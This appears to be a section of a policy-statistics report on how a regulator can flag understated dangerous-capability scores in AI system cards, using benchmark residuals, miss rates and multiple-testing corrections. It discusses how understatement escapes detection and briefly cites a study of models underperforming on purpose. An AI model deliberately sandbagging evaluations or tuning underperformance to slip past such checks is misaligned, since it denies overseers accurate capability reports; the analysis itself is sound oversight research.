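
Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, measured developer differences in score points. The study took published scores for 34 models from 10 developers and fitted a line predicting each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its score on SWE-bench Verified:

science score = 46.4 + 0.513 × coding score

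The residuals had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, close to the 8 points in the invented cyber test. Amin averaged them by developer over a core set of 23 models, then tested the line by predicting a developer's scores from a line fitted only to other developers' models. The table shows the four developers with enough models for that test. The middle column, calculated from the residuals in the paper, gives the average error when the developer's own models were included in the fit.

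| Developer | Average residual, core models | Average error, own models in the fit | Average error, own models left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −6.9 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek | +1.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI | +3.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Google | +5.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points below the line. Amin calls this the largest shortfall of its kind in the data, but the paper lists Claude 3.5 Haiku at 26.2 points below. Google's average also depends on leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell 12.1 points short. Including that model would reduce the average from 5.5 to 2.0.

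Amin suggests an alert for any model more than 10 points from the line. Six of the 34 models fell more than 10 points below it, and five of them were Anthropic's. If these had been biology scores, a regulator who flagged shortfalls that large would have flagged five of Anthropic's eight reports and one of the other 26.

This is a single-author study of ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous-capability tests, and developers reported most of the scores themselves. The study also predicts scores from one coding test instead of a general index, so a model can get a negative residual because it is unusually good at coding. This is often true of Claude models, so their shortfalls would probably be smaller against a general index.

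### Residuals that move with computing time

GPT-5.4 appears twice in Amin's data, once at its standard setting and once at a setting that uses more computing while answering. Its science score is 84.2% at the standard setting and 92.0% with more computing, which moves its residual from −1.8 to +6.0 points without retraining. Amin entered the same coding score for both settings. If the extra computing also improved the coding score, the real change in the residual would be smaller.

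Settings may also explain much of Anthropic's average shortfall. Amin gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a science score of 68.0%, but Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI* reports 78.2% with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. That score would remove almost all of the model's 10.3-point shortfall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Amin uses 74.1%, while MindStudio, a platform for building AI applications, lists 79.9% in standard mode and 87.5% with extended thinking. The extended-thinking score would remove the model's 13.1-point shortfall. Using the extended-thinking scores for these two models would move Anthropic's average from −6.9 to −3.6.

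A regulator can't correct for this with a fixed allowance, because extra computing raises scores on some tests more than others. In MindStudio's figures, extended thinking raised Sonnet 4.6's science score by 7.6 points, left its scientific programming score almost unchanged and lowered its tool-use score by 3.8 points. The calibration scores and the new score therefore need to come from comparable settings. Flagging a shortfall caused by low-effort testing still counts as correct.

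### Effective sample size

Models from one developer partly repeat each other's information. Effective sample size is the number of independent models that would tell the regulator as much about the height of the curve:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per developer, and ρ is the within-lab correlation, which measures how similar the residuals of two models from the same developer are. Every model counts in full when ρ = 0, while all of a developer's models together count as one when ρ = 1.

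Amin's 34 residuals have a correlation of about 0.24 between models from the same developer, which reduces the effective sample size to 34 / (1 + 5.3 × 0.24), or about 15. This formula uses an average of 6.3 models per developer, weighted by each developer's number of models, because OpenAI has ten models and Anthropic eight, while five of the 10 developers have one each. The simple average of 3.4 would give an effective sample size of about 22, which is too high. For the 23 core models, the correlation is 0.39 and the effective sample size is only about 10. Both correlations are rough estimates because there are so few developers.

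The interval widens only modestly. In the invented cyber test, replacing 34 models with 15 would move the 5% flag line from 14.5 points below the prediction to about 16.5. Scores from new developers would help more than further releases from the same firms, because with ten equally represented developers and a correlation of 0.24, the effective sample size cannot exceed 42, even with thousands of models.

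Widening the interval doesn't spread false alarms more evenly across developers. Neither does conformal calibration, because its guarantee fails for a firm whose prediction errors cluster at the low end. For a developer with no track record, it is safer to treat each past developer, rather than each model, as one data point. With one past error from each of ten developers, the lowest false-alarm rate a regulator could guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

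Models can also be related in ways that their developers' names don't show. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the larger leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points there and by 2.2 on the smaller leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

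These matches are on single questions, so they can't be put into the formula as a correlation between total scores, but they suggest that grouping by developer leaves out some dependence. Mistakes that all strong models share matter less for fairness, because they shift the whole curve and not just one firm's scores.

### A separate baseline for each developer

A regulator could correct for this by adding each developer's usual residual to the predictions for that developer. With Amin's data, the regulator would lower Anthropic's predicted science scores by 6.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then fall 6.2 points short of its prediction instead of 13.1.

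Comparing a firm's scores with its own baseline also makes habitual understatement look normal. If a firm understates every score by 15 points, its usual residual, and therefore its baseline, will be about 15 points too low, and the next understated score won't stand out. Always testing at low effort has the same effect, even if the firm doesn't intend it. In Amin's data, for example, the low-effort Claude scores would lower Anthropic's baseline and make later low-effort scores look ordinary.

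Even a curve with no developer baselines hides part of a firm's usual shortfall, because the firm's own scores pull the curve towards them. Anthropic's eight models average 9.3 points below the line fitted to all 34 models, but about 12 points below a line fitted only to the other 26. A regulator should therefore exclude a firm's models when fitting the curve used to judge that firm. This makes predictions less accurate, especially for DeepSeek, whose average error rose from 6.5 to 10.6 points.

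Baselines also go out of date. DeepSeek's residual fell from +11.2 to −4.7 over four releases. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Amin had fixed the line, so it is a good test of an Anthropic baseline. The common line predicted a science score of 91.3%, and the model scored 94.2%. Subtracting Anthropic's usual 6.9 points would have made the prediction much worse, at 84.4%. If Anthropic had reported 80%, understating the score by about 14 points, the shortfall would have been 11 points against the common line but only 4 against Anthropic's own baseline.

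#### Partial pooling

A compromise, called partial pooling, is to move each developer's baseline only part of the way towards its average residual, and further when there are more models to average. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, uses partial pooling for families of models, giving each family its own starting level and rate of improvement with size. It warns that leaving these terms out makes confidence intervals too narrow.

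For a developer with m earlier models, the simplest version multiplies the average residual by

weight = m × ρ / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With the core models' correlation of 0.39, Amin's averages would give these baselines:

| Developer | Core models | Average residual | Weight | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | −6.9 | 0.82 | −5.7 |
| OpenAI | 5 | +3.1 | 0.76 | +2.4 |
| Google | 4 | +5.5 | 0.72 | +4.0 |
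| Meta | 1 | +2.4 | 0.39 | +0.9 |

Partial pooling stops the regulator from reading too much into one or two models, but it only slows the rate at which the regulator's predictions adjust to a firm's consistent understatement. If a firm understates every score by 20 points, 12 of those points would still show up as a shortfall after one earlier report, but fewer than 4 would after seven. Consistent understatement would also make the firm's residuals more alike, which raises the estimated correlation and therefore the weight given to the firm's earlier reports.

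The regulator could limit how far a baseline may move, or count a large negative average only after the firm explains it. A better safeguard is to estimate baselines only from tests that someone other than the developer ran, but very few scores are available for dangerous capabilities. On CyScenarioBench, the test of complete cyberattacks, Epoch AI lists scores between 16.6% and 36.7% for three Anthropic models, but only one score each for Google and Meta, both zero. From a single zero, the regulator can't tell whether the score reflects the developer's habits or a test that was too hard for its model.

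### More than one capability factor

The regulator could instead predict a model's cyber score from two or three numbers that summarise its other abilities. If a developer neglects long practical tasks, its models should do poorly on ordinary benchmarks of such tasks, which will lower the predicted cyber score. If the developer understates only its dangerous-capability scores, its ordinary benchmark scores won't change and the shortfall will remain. Developers also have a commercial reason to score as well as they can on ordinary benchmarks. This method deals with habitual understatement better than any baseline built from a developer's own reports.

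Predicting scores from several factors instead of one probably improves accuracy only modestly. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, all run by one operator. The usual comparison with random data supported only one factor, but three factors predicted left-out scores on tests of professional work better than one did. They reduced the squared error by 0.037, with score variance set to 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and one index leaves a residual standard deviation of 8, that improvement would reduce the residual to about 7. Three factors did better than one with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Zhu also kept the other professional-work benchmarks among the predictors, which made the task easier.

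Correlations between benchmarks suggest a gain of similar size. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, predicting a score from a benchmark in the same category rather than a different one would reduce the residual standard deviation by about a sixth.

Extra factors may help more when the models are closely matched. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the main factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. A general index is therefore less informative about differences between models of similar size.

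Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a working example of a second factor. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. The cyber version adds 34 cyber benchmarks. A regulator could build a cyber index that excludes the test under scrutiny, but many of the other cyber scores come from developers' own reports. A developer that understated all its cyber scores would lower its model's cyber index too, so the regulator should use independently run tests where it can.

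A field-specific index would also help with specialist models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that such models may have a low general index despite being very capable in their own field. The general index would therefore underpredict a biology specialist's biology score, and a report that understated that score could go unflagged.

Ordinary benchmarks cannot predict a weakness that a developer deliberately creates in one dangerous field. According to ITPro, Anthropic said it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. If those efforts worked, the regulator would wrongly flag an accurate report, as with Claude Opus 5, even after accounting for the model's programming skill. The residual would look the same if the efforts had failed and the developer had understated the score.

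## How much understatement goes unnoticed

The false-alarm rate a regulator chooses determines the score below which a report is flagged, and therefore affects the share of understated scores that pass. That share also depends on the size of the understatement, since a small one is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models.

### Miss rates and statistical power

A shortfall is the understatement plus any gap between the sound score and the curve's prediction, and a model that is better than predicted can partly offset its developer's understatement. Suppose a model would have scored 80% on the invented cyber test, where the curve predicts 73%. If its developer reports 60%, the understatement is 20 points but the shortfall is only 13, and the report passes.

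With 20 earlier models and a 5% false-alarm rate, the flag line in that example is 15.6 points below the prediction. A 10-point understatement therefore leads to a flag only if the sound score would have been at least 5.6 points low already. Sound scores miss their predictions with a standard deviation of about 9 points, made up of the 8-point scatter between models and some uncertainty about the curve, so this happens a little over a quarter of the time. A 20-point understatement escapes only if the model would have beaten its prediction by more than 4.4 points, which happens about 31% of the time. In general,

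miss rate ≈ Φ((flag line − understatement) / 9.0)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The flag line also varies with the particular 20 models, because the regulator has to estimate the scatter from them. Averaging over that variation, using the noncentral t distribution, changes most results by a point or two and gives these miss rates:

| Understatement | Miss rate, 5% false alarms | Miss rate, 1% false alarms |
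|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 87% | 96% |
| 10 points | 72% | 90% |
| 15 points | 52% | 78% |
| 20 points | 31% | 60% |
| 30 points | 6% | 22% |

Statistical power is the probability of catching an understatement of a given size, or one minus the miss rate. At the 5% line, the flag catches a 10-point understatement 28% of the time and a 20-point one 69% of the time. Researchers often aim for 80% power, and the smallest effect a study can detect with that power is its minimum detectable effect. Here it is roughly the flag line plus 0.84 × 9.0, or 23 points.

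| Earlier models | Smallest understatement caught 80% of the time, 5% false alarms | Same, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39 points | 70 points |
| 8 | 29 points | 43 points |
| 20 | 23 points | 31 points |
| 34 | 22 points | 28 points |
| Unlimited | 20 points | 25 points |

If a regulator has five earlier models for comparison and allows a 1% false-alarm rate, it could count on noticing an understated score only if the developer reported about 3% instead of 73%.

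Prediction errors on real benchmarks give similar numbers. Based on the intervals that Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured, the 5% line falls about 13.5 points below the prediction. Interpolating between their interval widths suggests that this line would miss roughly 70% of 10-point understatements and 17% of 20-point ones.

Running a test more times reduces the noise between runs, but not the real differences between models of equal general ability. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example by Miller in which sampling more answers per question cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. If noise between runs caused half of the residual variance in the cyber example, and testers reran every model often enough to eliminate it, the smallest understatement caught 80% of the time would fall from 23 points to about 16.

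Honest differences in testing effort often change scores by less than that. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, each gained just under 8 points in science when given more computing power. At the 5% line, a regulator would miss about four in five understatements of that size.

For some tests, nobody outside the company that ran them can tell how large the understatement might be. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a budget of one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for an RNA design task, and compared its results with those of people who had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It asks Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with more computing power, or justify the limit.

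Experiments on deliberate underperformance can't yet provide measured rates to replace these calculations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten models and one detecting team, which could not repeat the exercise without already knowing the answers. For this reason, the paper says it can't estimate detection rates.

### Why points are a poor measure of danger

A small understatement can matter more than a large one if the score is close to a threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Understating the lower score by 0.02 would have put it below the threshold. On a different virology test, which includes images, the threshold is 0.221, the average score of human experts, and the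 model scored 0.58. Understating that score by 0.30 would still have left it above the threshold.

If both tests behaved like the invented cyber test, the regulator would catch the 30-point understatement 94% of the time and the 2-point one 8% of the time. It would also flag 5% of sound scores, so the flag is almost useless against the smaller understatement.

Suppose another developer's model would score 81% on a test where 80% calls for stronger safeguards. The curve predicts 78%, and the developer reports 79%. The reported score is above the prediction, so there is no shortfall to flag, but the 2-point understatement puts the model below the threshold. Even with calibration data from unlimited earlier models, catching an understatement of this size 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate would require a residual standard deviation of 0.8 points, a tenth of the one assumed here.

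Unnoticed understatement does limited damage because a single score rarely decides the outcome. Anthropic uses a wider set of evidence, including expert trials, to judge whether a model meets its biological threshold. It also already applies the safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. An understatement of two points on one virology task would probably have changed nothing for Claude Mythos 5.1.

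Some scores do fall close to a threshold, though. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model solved 21 of 45 hard software tasks, two short of the threshold of more than half. On a set of AI research tasks, it scored 0.604. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a level of research ability it was watching for, while a higher score would need closer scrutiny. Understating the score by 0.005 would have removed the reason for that scrutiny.

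Developers can allow for some error by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such safety buffers, measured in months of progress or in "effective compute", which reflects the resources behind a model. A buffer also absorbs small understatements. In the running example, it would have to be worth about 23 percentage points to cover everything the flag can't reliably catch. On that test, a fall from 73% to 50% corresponds to 10 points on the general capability index, half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

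### When the earlier scores are understated too

All these miss rates depend on a sound calibration set. If every developer under-elicits by the same amount, c, the fitted intercept is a − c instead of a. The new score is also c points too low, so c cancels out of the residual. Residuals average zero whether c is 5 points or 40, and the regulator flags only the usual 5% of reports. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly warn that their predictor estimates the score extrapolated from the public record, not the score a controlled re-evaluation would find.

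Understatement in even a few earlier scores can make new understatement harder to catch. Suppose that four of the 20 earlier scores are 20 points too low, and that these four models are spread evenly across the range of general ability. The fitted line drops by 4 points. Because the four low scores look like ordinary scatter, the estimated residual standard deviation also rises from 8 points to about 11.6. The flag line moves from 15.6 points below the correct prediction to almost 27 points below it. A new 20-point understatement then goes unflagged about 75% of the time instead of 31%, slightly more often than a 10-point understatement did with sound data.

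The effect depends on which models have understated scores, because errors at either end of the line change its slope. The table assumes that the models are evenly spaced and, as before, that the new model is two standard deviations above their average.

| Four understated scores among 20 | Change in the new model's prediction | Actual false-alarm rate | Miss rate for a 20-point understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
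| None | 0 | 5% | 31% |
| Spread evenly | −4 points | 0.3% | 75% |
| The four most capable models | −15 points | Below 0.1% | 94% |
| The four least capable models | +7 points | 10% | 20% |

If the four fall at random, the average miss rate is about 72%. Understatement would be concentrated among the most capable models if developers had only recently begun to test lightly.

A low false-alarm rate can therefore be a sign of bad calibration data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds the same effect in conformal methods. When the reference data contain outliers, the false-alarm rate often falls well below the intended rate and the detector loses power, sometimes a lot.

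Suppose the regulator flags a score only if its shortfall exceeds all 20 past shortfalls, and four of those come from scores that were 20 points too low. A new score that is also 20 points too low is no more likely than any of those four to have the largest shortfall of the five, so its chance of exceeding the other four is one in five. To be flagged, it must also exceed the remaining 16, so the miss rate is at least 80%.

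### Robust fitting and its limits

The standard response is to fit the curve with a method that gives unusual scores less influence. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a score 20 points off the line counts 16 times as much as one 5 points off. Minimising absolute errors instead reduces that to four times. Least trimmed squares goes further by searching for, say, the 16 of 20 models that best fit a common line and ignoring the other four. The regulator can also estimate the scatter by multiplying the median absolute residual by 1.48, which matches the standard deviation if the residuals follow a bell curve.

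If trimming removed exactly the four understated scores, the miss rate for a 20-point understatement would fall from 75% to about 34%, close to the rate with 20 sound scores. Real methods won't do that well, because 20 points is only two and a half times the normal scatter, so the sound and understated scores overlap. With absolute errors and the median-based estimate of scatter, the prediction still drops by about 2.5 points, the estimated scatter is still about 10.5, and the miss rate is roughly 60 to 65%.

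Removing low scores too readily causes more false alarms. If all 20 earlier scores were sound and the regulator dropped the four furthest below the line, the prediction would rise by almost 3 points and the estimated scatter would shrink from 8 points to about 6. The real false-alarm rate would then be roughly 15%, not 5%. Honest developers whose models are weak in the field would face most of the extra false alarms, because the regulator dropped scores like theirs.

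Robust methods also assume that most of the data is sound. They can't help when more than half of the earlier scores are understated, because the understated scores then define what is normal. They are also less reliable when fewer scores are understated but those scores include all the most capable models. Four low scores at the top of the capability range are consistent with one another, so a regulator can't tell from the scores alone whether developers tested lightly or progress on that test slowed down. The 2025 study's explanation of why contamination makes detectors too cautious also assumes that the outliers aren't adversarial. A developer who knows the rule can keep an understatement small enough that trimming doesn't remove it.

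Independent retesting gives the regulator information that no fitting method can extract from the reported scores. Suppose an outside team retests five earlier models with strong elicitation and measures the gap between each model's new and reported scores. Differences between models cancel out because each model is compared with itself. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, their average has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a 10-point understatement shared by all five would be easy to see. About half of the ordinary benchmark scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected came from someone other than the model's developer, but dangerous-capability tests have far fewer independent scores.

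### From missed scores to delayed detection

Missing one report may only delay detection until the developer's next model. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is an early formal treatment of such delays. It covers dangerous-capability testing in general, not residual flags. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that testers have tests for every level. A test above the AI system's true level always comes back negative, while a test at or below it may detect the capability or miss it. The testers estimate the system's level as the highest one that any test detects.

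The main quantity is the test sensitivity rate, r(y), which measures how densely and reliably the tests cover danger level y. If the true level is T, the chance that the testers' estimate is no higher than some lower level L is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from L to T

This is the probability that every test between L and T detects nothing. If the rate is a constant k, the probability simplifies to exp(−k × (T − L)). With k = 0.5, a system two levels past a danger threshold would go unnoticed with probability exp(−1), or about 37%. With k = 2, the probability would be about 2%.

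Bova and colleagues ran illustrative scenarios in which danger rose by one level per time step and the threshold was level 5 on a scale of 10. The better tests were four times as sensitive as the weaker ones. When the tests detected the crossing, the average delay was 0.5 steps with the better tests and 1.5 with the weaker ones. The weaker tests missed the crossing just under 10% of the time. Bova and colleagues then cut the sensitivity above level 6 to 0.1, to represent a lack of funding for harder tests, and the weaker tests missed the crossing 40% of the time. When the threshold was above the level where sensitivity dropped, the chance of a miss exceeded 80%, however good the tests were at lower levels.

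When a regulator uses residual flags, a second release gives it another chance to catch understatement, but this helps less if results from the same lab are correlated. If a developer understated two successive releases by 20 points, the regulator would miss both about 10% of the time if the misses were independent, but about 15% of the time with the within-lab correlation of 0.39 from Amin's core models. The chance of missing both rises further if the regulator adds the first understated score to the calibration set.

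The 2024 model leaves out false positives, so it can't show what a regulator gives up by making tests more sensitive. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and say false positives are plausible in real test suites. They also considered applying the model to published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models, but found it hard to infer sensitivity rates from the results. The scenario numbers are therefore illustrative and don't estimate how often real testing fails.

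Later work again accounts for both kinds of error. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a hypothesis to be tested statistically, with a test that has its own power. If a model fails all 29 of 29 attempts, they can conclude at the 5% level that it succeeds less than 10% of the time. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of failing all 29, so the test would usually fail to confirm a true claim. They also give a procedure that checks results as they arrive and needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They find that several widely cited negative results had too little power to support the policy claims attached to them.

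*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) also measures delay, for a company that may misreport its figures over many rounds. It records the first audited round in which the gap between the reported and true figures exceeds a threshold, and adds up the misreporting in unaudited rounds. The second measure reflects harm that a miss rate leaves out, because a small understatement that lasts for years can affect more people than a large one caught quickly. However, both measures compare reported figures with true ones, while a regulator using residuals has only a prediction.

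In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. The ratio is the probability of a clean result if the risk is high, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. A safety test with 520 prompts and no harmful answers has a ratio of 0.77 if high risk means one harmful answer in 1,000 prompts and acceptable risk means one in 2,000.

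At the 5% line, a score understated by 10 points passes without a flag 72% of the time, and a sound score does so 95% of the time. Passing therefore lowers the odds of a 10-point understatement by only about a quarter (0.72/0.95 = 0.76). For a 20-point understatement the ratio is 0.33, so passing lowers the odds by two thirds.

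## Checking many scores at once

The false-alarm and miss rates given so far apply to a single score. A system card contains many scores, and each one the regulator checks is another chance of a false alarm. A regulator who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate per score will flag far more than 5% of sound reports.

### How many scores a report contains

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has about 12 headline scores. Seven are in biology: two long virology tasks, a virology test with images, a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, a prediction score and a design score for the RNA task, and a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble. Four are in cyber, and one measures how well the model diagnoses faults that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Chemistry has only expert ratings. Counting every measure and test condition separately would more than double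 the total.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers ten biology tests and six automated cyber tests, not counting any for AI self-improvement. A regulator couldn't fit a curve for five of these 16, because three of the biology tests are new and use unpublished laboratory data, and two of the cyber tests are internal. That leaves 11, so ten is a realistic number of scores to check on a large card.

Other cards are shorter. Anthropic reported four cyber evaluations in depth for Claude Sonnet 5, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers three domains: weapons of mass destruction, cyber and harmful manipulation. The number of evaluations also varied widely a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek R1. Developers therefore have an incentive to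 report fewer tests, because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm and a developer that reports nothing can't be flagged.

If m sound scores are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that all of them pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − 0.95^m

| Sound scores checked | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected false alarms |
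|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.0 |

Twelve models with ten sound scores each would produce six false alarms on average.

Anyone who searches a long card for a suspiciously low number will probably find one. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed, yet it scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on at least three of the ten biology tests. On one of these, picking out the protein that binds to a target, Astra scored 0% and Sol scored 7.6%. Such drops show how uneven a strong model's results can be, though a drop from one model to the next isn't the same as a shortfall beyond the flag line.

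### When one model's residuals move together

The table assumes that the residuals are independent, but they probably aren't when they all belong to one model. The regulator uses the same general capability index for every prediction, so an error in the index shifts all the predictions in the same direction. Anthropic's in-house index puts Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169. On the invented cyber test, the predicted score would be 79% at the bottom of that interval and 92% at the top. Testing every domain with the same small computing budget would also lower all the residuals.

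Suppose the residuals in any two domains have a correlation of 0.5 and follow a bell curve. The chance of at least one false alarm among ten sound scores falls from 40% to about 25%. The expected number of false alarms stays at 0.5 because each score still has a 5% chance of one. With 12 models, the six expected false alarms would fall on about three reports instead of nearly five.

A regulator who treated several flags on one report as separate pieces of evidence would therefore be far too confident that it was unsound. If the residuals had a correlation of 0.5, about 6% of sound reports with ten scores would get three or more flags, compared with only about 1% if the residuals were independent.

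Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between residuals for dangerous-capability scores. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between ordinary benchmarks, but that is for raw scores, which rise together because general ability affects all of them. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation between a benchmark and general ability is 0.90. Two benchmarks that each had that correlation, and had nothing else in common, would have a correlation of 0.81 with each other. The observed 0.73 is lower, so residuals on ordinary benchmarks may have little correlation on average, or even a slightly negative one. This is a rough inference from medians, and the index of general ability includes the same benchmarks, which pushes the residual correlations down.

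Scores on tests within one domain should be more strongly correlated. OpenAI's virology test uses questions from SecureBio, whose own virology results appear in the same system card, and one of OpenAI's two internal cyber tests is an updated version of a public one. A correlation of 0.5 seems plausible between two biology tests or two cyber tests, but high between a biology test and a cyber test.

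### Two kinds of error rate

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false alarm in a chosen group of scores, called the family. A regulator who wants at most 5% of sound reports to receive any flag should treat the scores in each report as a family and keep this rate at or below 5%.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of flags that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no flags. Controlling it at 5% allows some false alarms, as long as they are few compared with the correct flags. The rate is an average over many reports, so it doesn't mean that each flag in a particular report has a 5% chance of being wrong.

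If every score is sound, all flags are false and the family-wise error rate equals the false discovery rate, but the two differ when some scores are understated. A report with 19 correct flags and one false alarm counts as a family-wise error, though only 5% of its flags are false discoveries.

Both kinds of correction use p-values. Here, a p-value is the probability that a sound score would fall at least as far below its prediction as the reported score did. In the running example with 20 earlier models, a reported score of 55% against a prediction of 73% has a p-value of about 3%.

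#### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg on one report

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of scores. With ten scores and a 5% limit, the regulator flags a score only if its p-value is 0.5% or less. However the scores are correlated, the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances, which is at most 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, controls the false discovery rate. The regulator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of k × 5% / 10. The regulator then finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and flags the scores ranked 1 to k. The table applies this to an invented report.

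| Rank | Test | p-value | Limit at this rank | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploit writing | 0.2% | 0.5% | Yes |
| 2 | Network attack | 1.2% | 1.0% | No |
| 3 | Virology troubleshooting | 1.4% | 1.5% | Yes |
| 4 | Laboratory protocols | 1.9% | 2.0% | Yes |
| 5 | Chemistry knowledge | 4.1% | 2.5% | No |
| 6 | Autonomous research | 9% | 3.0% | No |
| 7 | DNA design | 22% | 3.5% | No |
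| 8 | Protein prediction | 41% | 4.0% | No |
| 9 | Bug finding | 63% | 4.5% | No |
| 10 | Persuasion | 88% | 5.0% | No |

Without correction, the regulator would flag the first five tests. The Bonferroni correction flags only exploit writing. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first four tests, including the network attack, even though its p-value is above its own limit. The procedure finds the last test in the ranking whose p-value is within its limit, here the fourth, and flags that test and every one before it.

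The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the scores are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. It might not hold if models that are stronger in one field tend to be weaker in another. A version that works under any dependence divides all the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. It would flag nothing in this report, because the first limit would be 0.17% and the smallest p-value is 0.2%.

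Benjamini-Hochberg has a more serious problem if the family includes several developers. Suppose a regulator pools 120 scores from 12 reports, and one firm has a score with a p-value of 0.4%. The limit doesn't reach 0.4% until rank 10, so whether the regulator flags this score can depend on how far rivals' scores fell below their predictions, which would be hard to justify to the firm. Treating each report as its own family avoids this problem, but then 12 sound reports, each with a 5% family-wise rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one flagged report. Applying Bonferroni to all 120 scores would lower that chance to 5% and move the flag line in the running example to about 36 points below the prediction.

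### The cost in missed understatement

Even within a single report, a Bonferroni correction makes misses much more common. With 20 earlier models, lowering the false-alarm rate per score from 5% to 0.5% moves the flag line from 15.6 points below the prediction to about 26. The miss rate rises from 31% to 71% for a 20-point understatement, and from 6% to about a third for a 30-point one. The smallest understatement that the regulator would catch 80% of the time grows from 23 points to 34.

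Small calibration sets make this worse. The corrected line is 39 points below the prediction when the set has eight earlier models and 69 points below when it has five.

These lines also depend on the far tail of the error distribution, where the bell curve is least reliable. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a regulator who assumed a bell curve with the same median error and aimed to flag 0.5% of sound scores would flag about 2.2%. Across ten independent scores, the family-wise rate would be about 20%, four times the intended rate. Conformal calibration does not assume a bell curve, but it would need 199 past errors per test to guarantee a 0.5% rate.

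Correlation between scores makes the Bonferroni correction a little too strict. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the ten scores, the true family-wise error rate would be about 3.6%.

### Should trivial tests weaken the check on severe ones?

Understating a bioweapons score by 20 points is equally dangerous whether the card has one other test or nine, but the Bonferroni correction makes the regulator less likely to notice when there are nine. A developer could exploit this by reporting more tests of harmless skills. Going from ten scores to 20 would raise the shortfall needed for a flag from 26 points to 29.

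This is a good argument against dividing the error allowance equally, but it doesn't justify ignoring the number of tests, because the severe domains also contain many tests. Mythos 5.1 has seven biology scores, and checking each at 5% would give a 30% chance of at least one false alarm if the scores were independent and sound. For the ten biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, the chance would be 40%.

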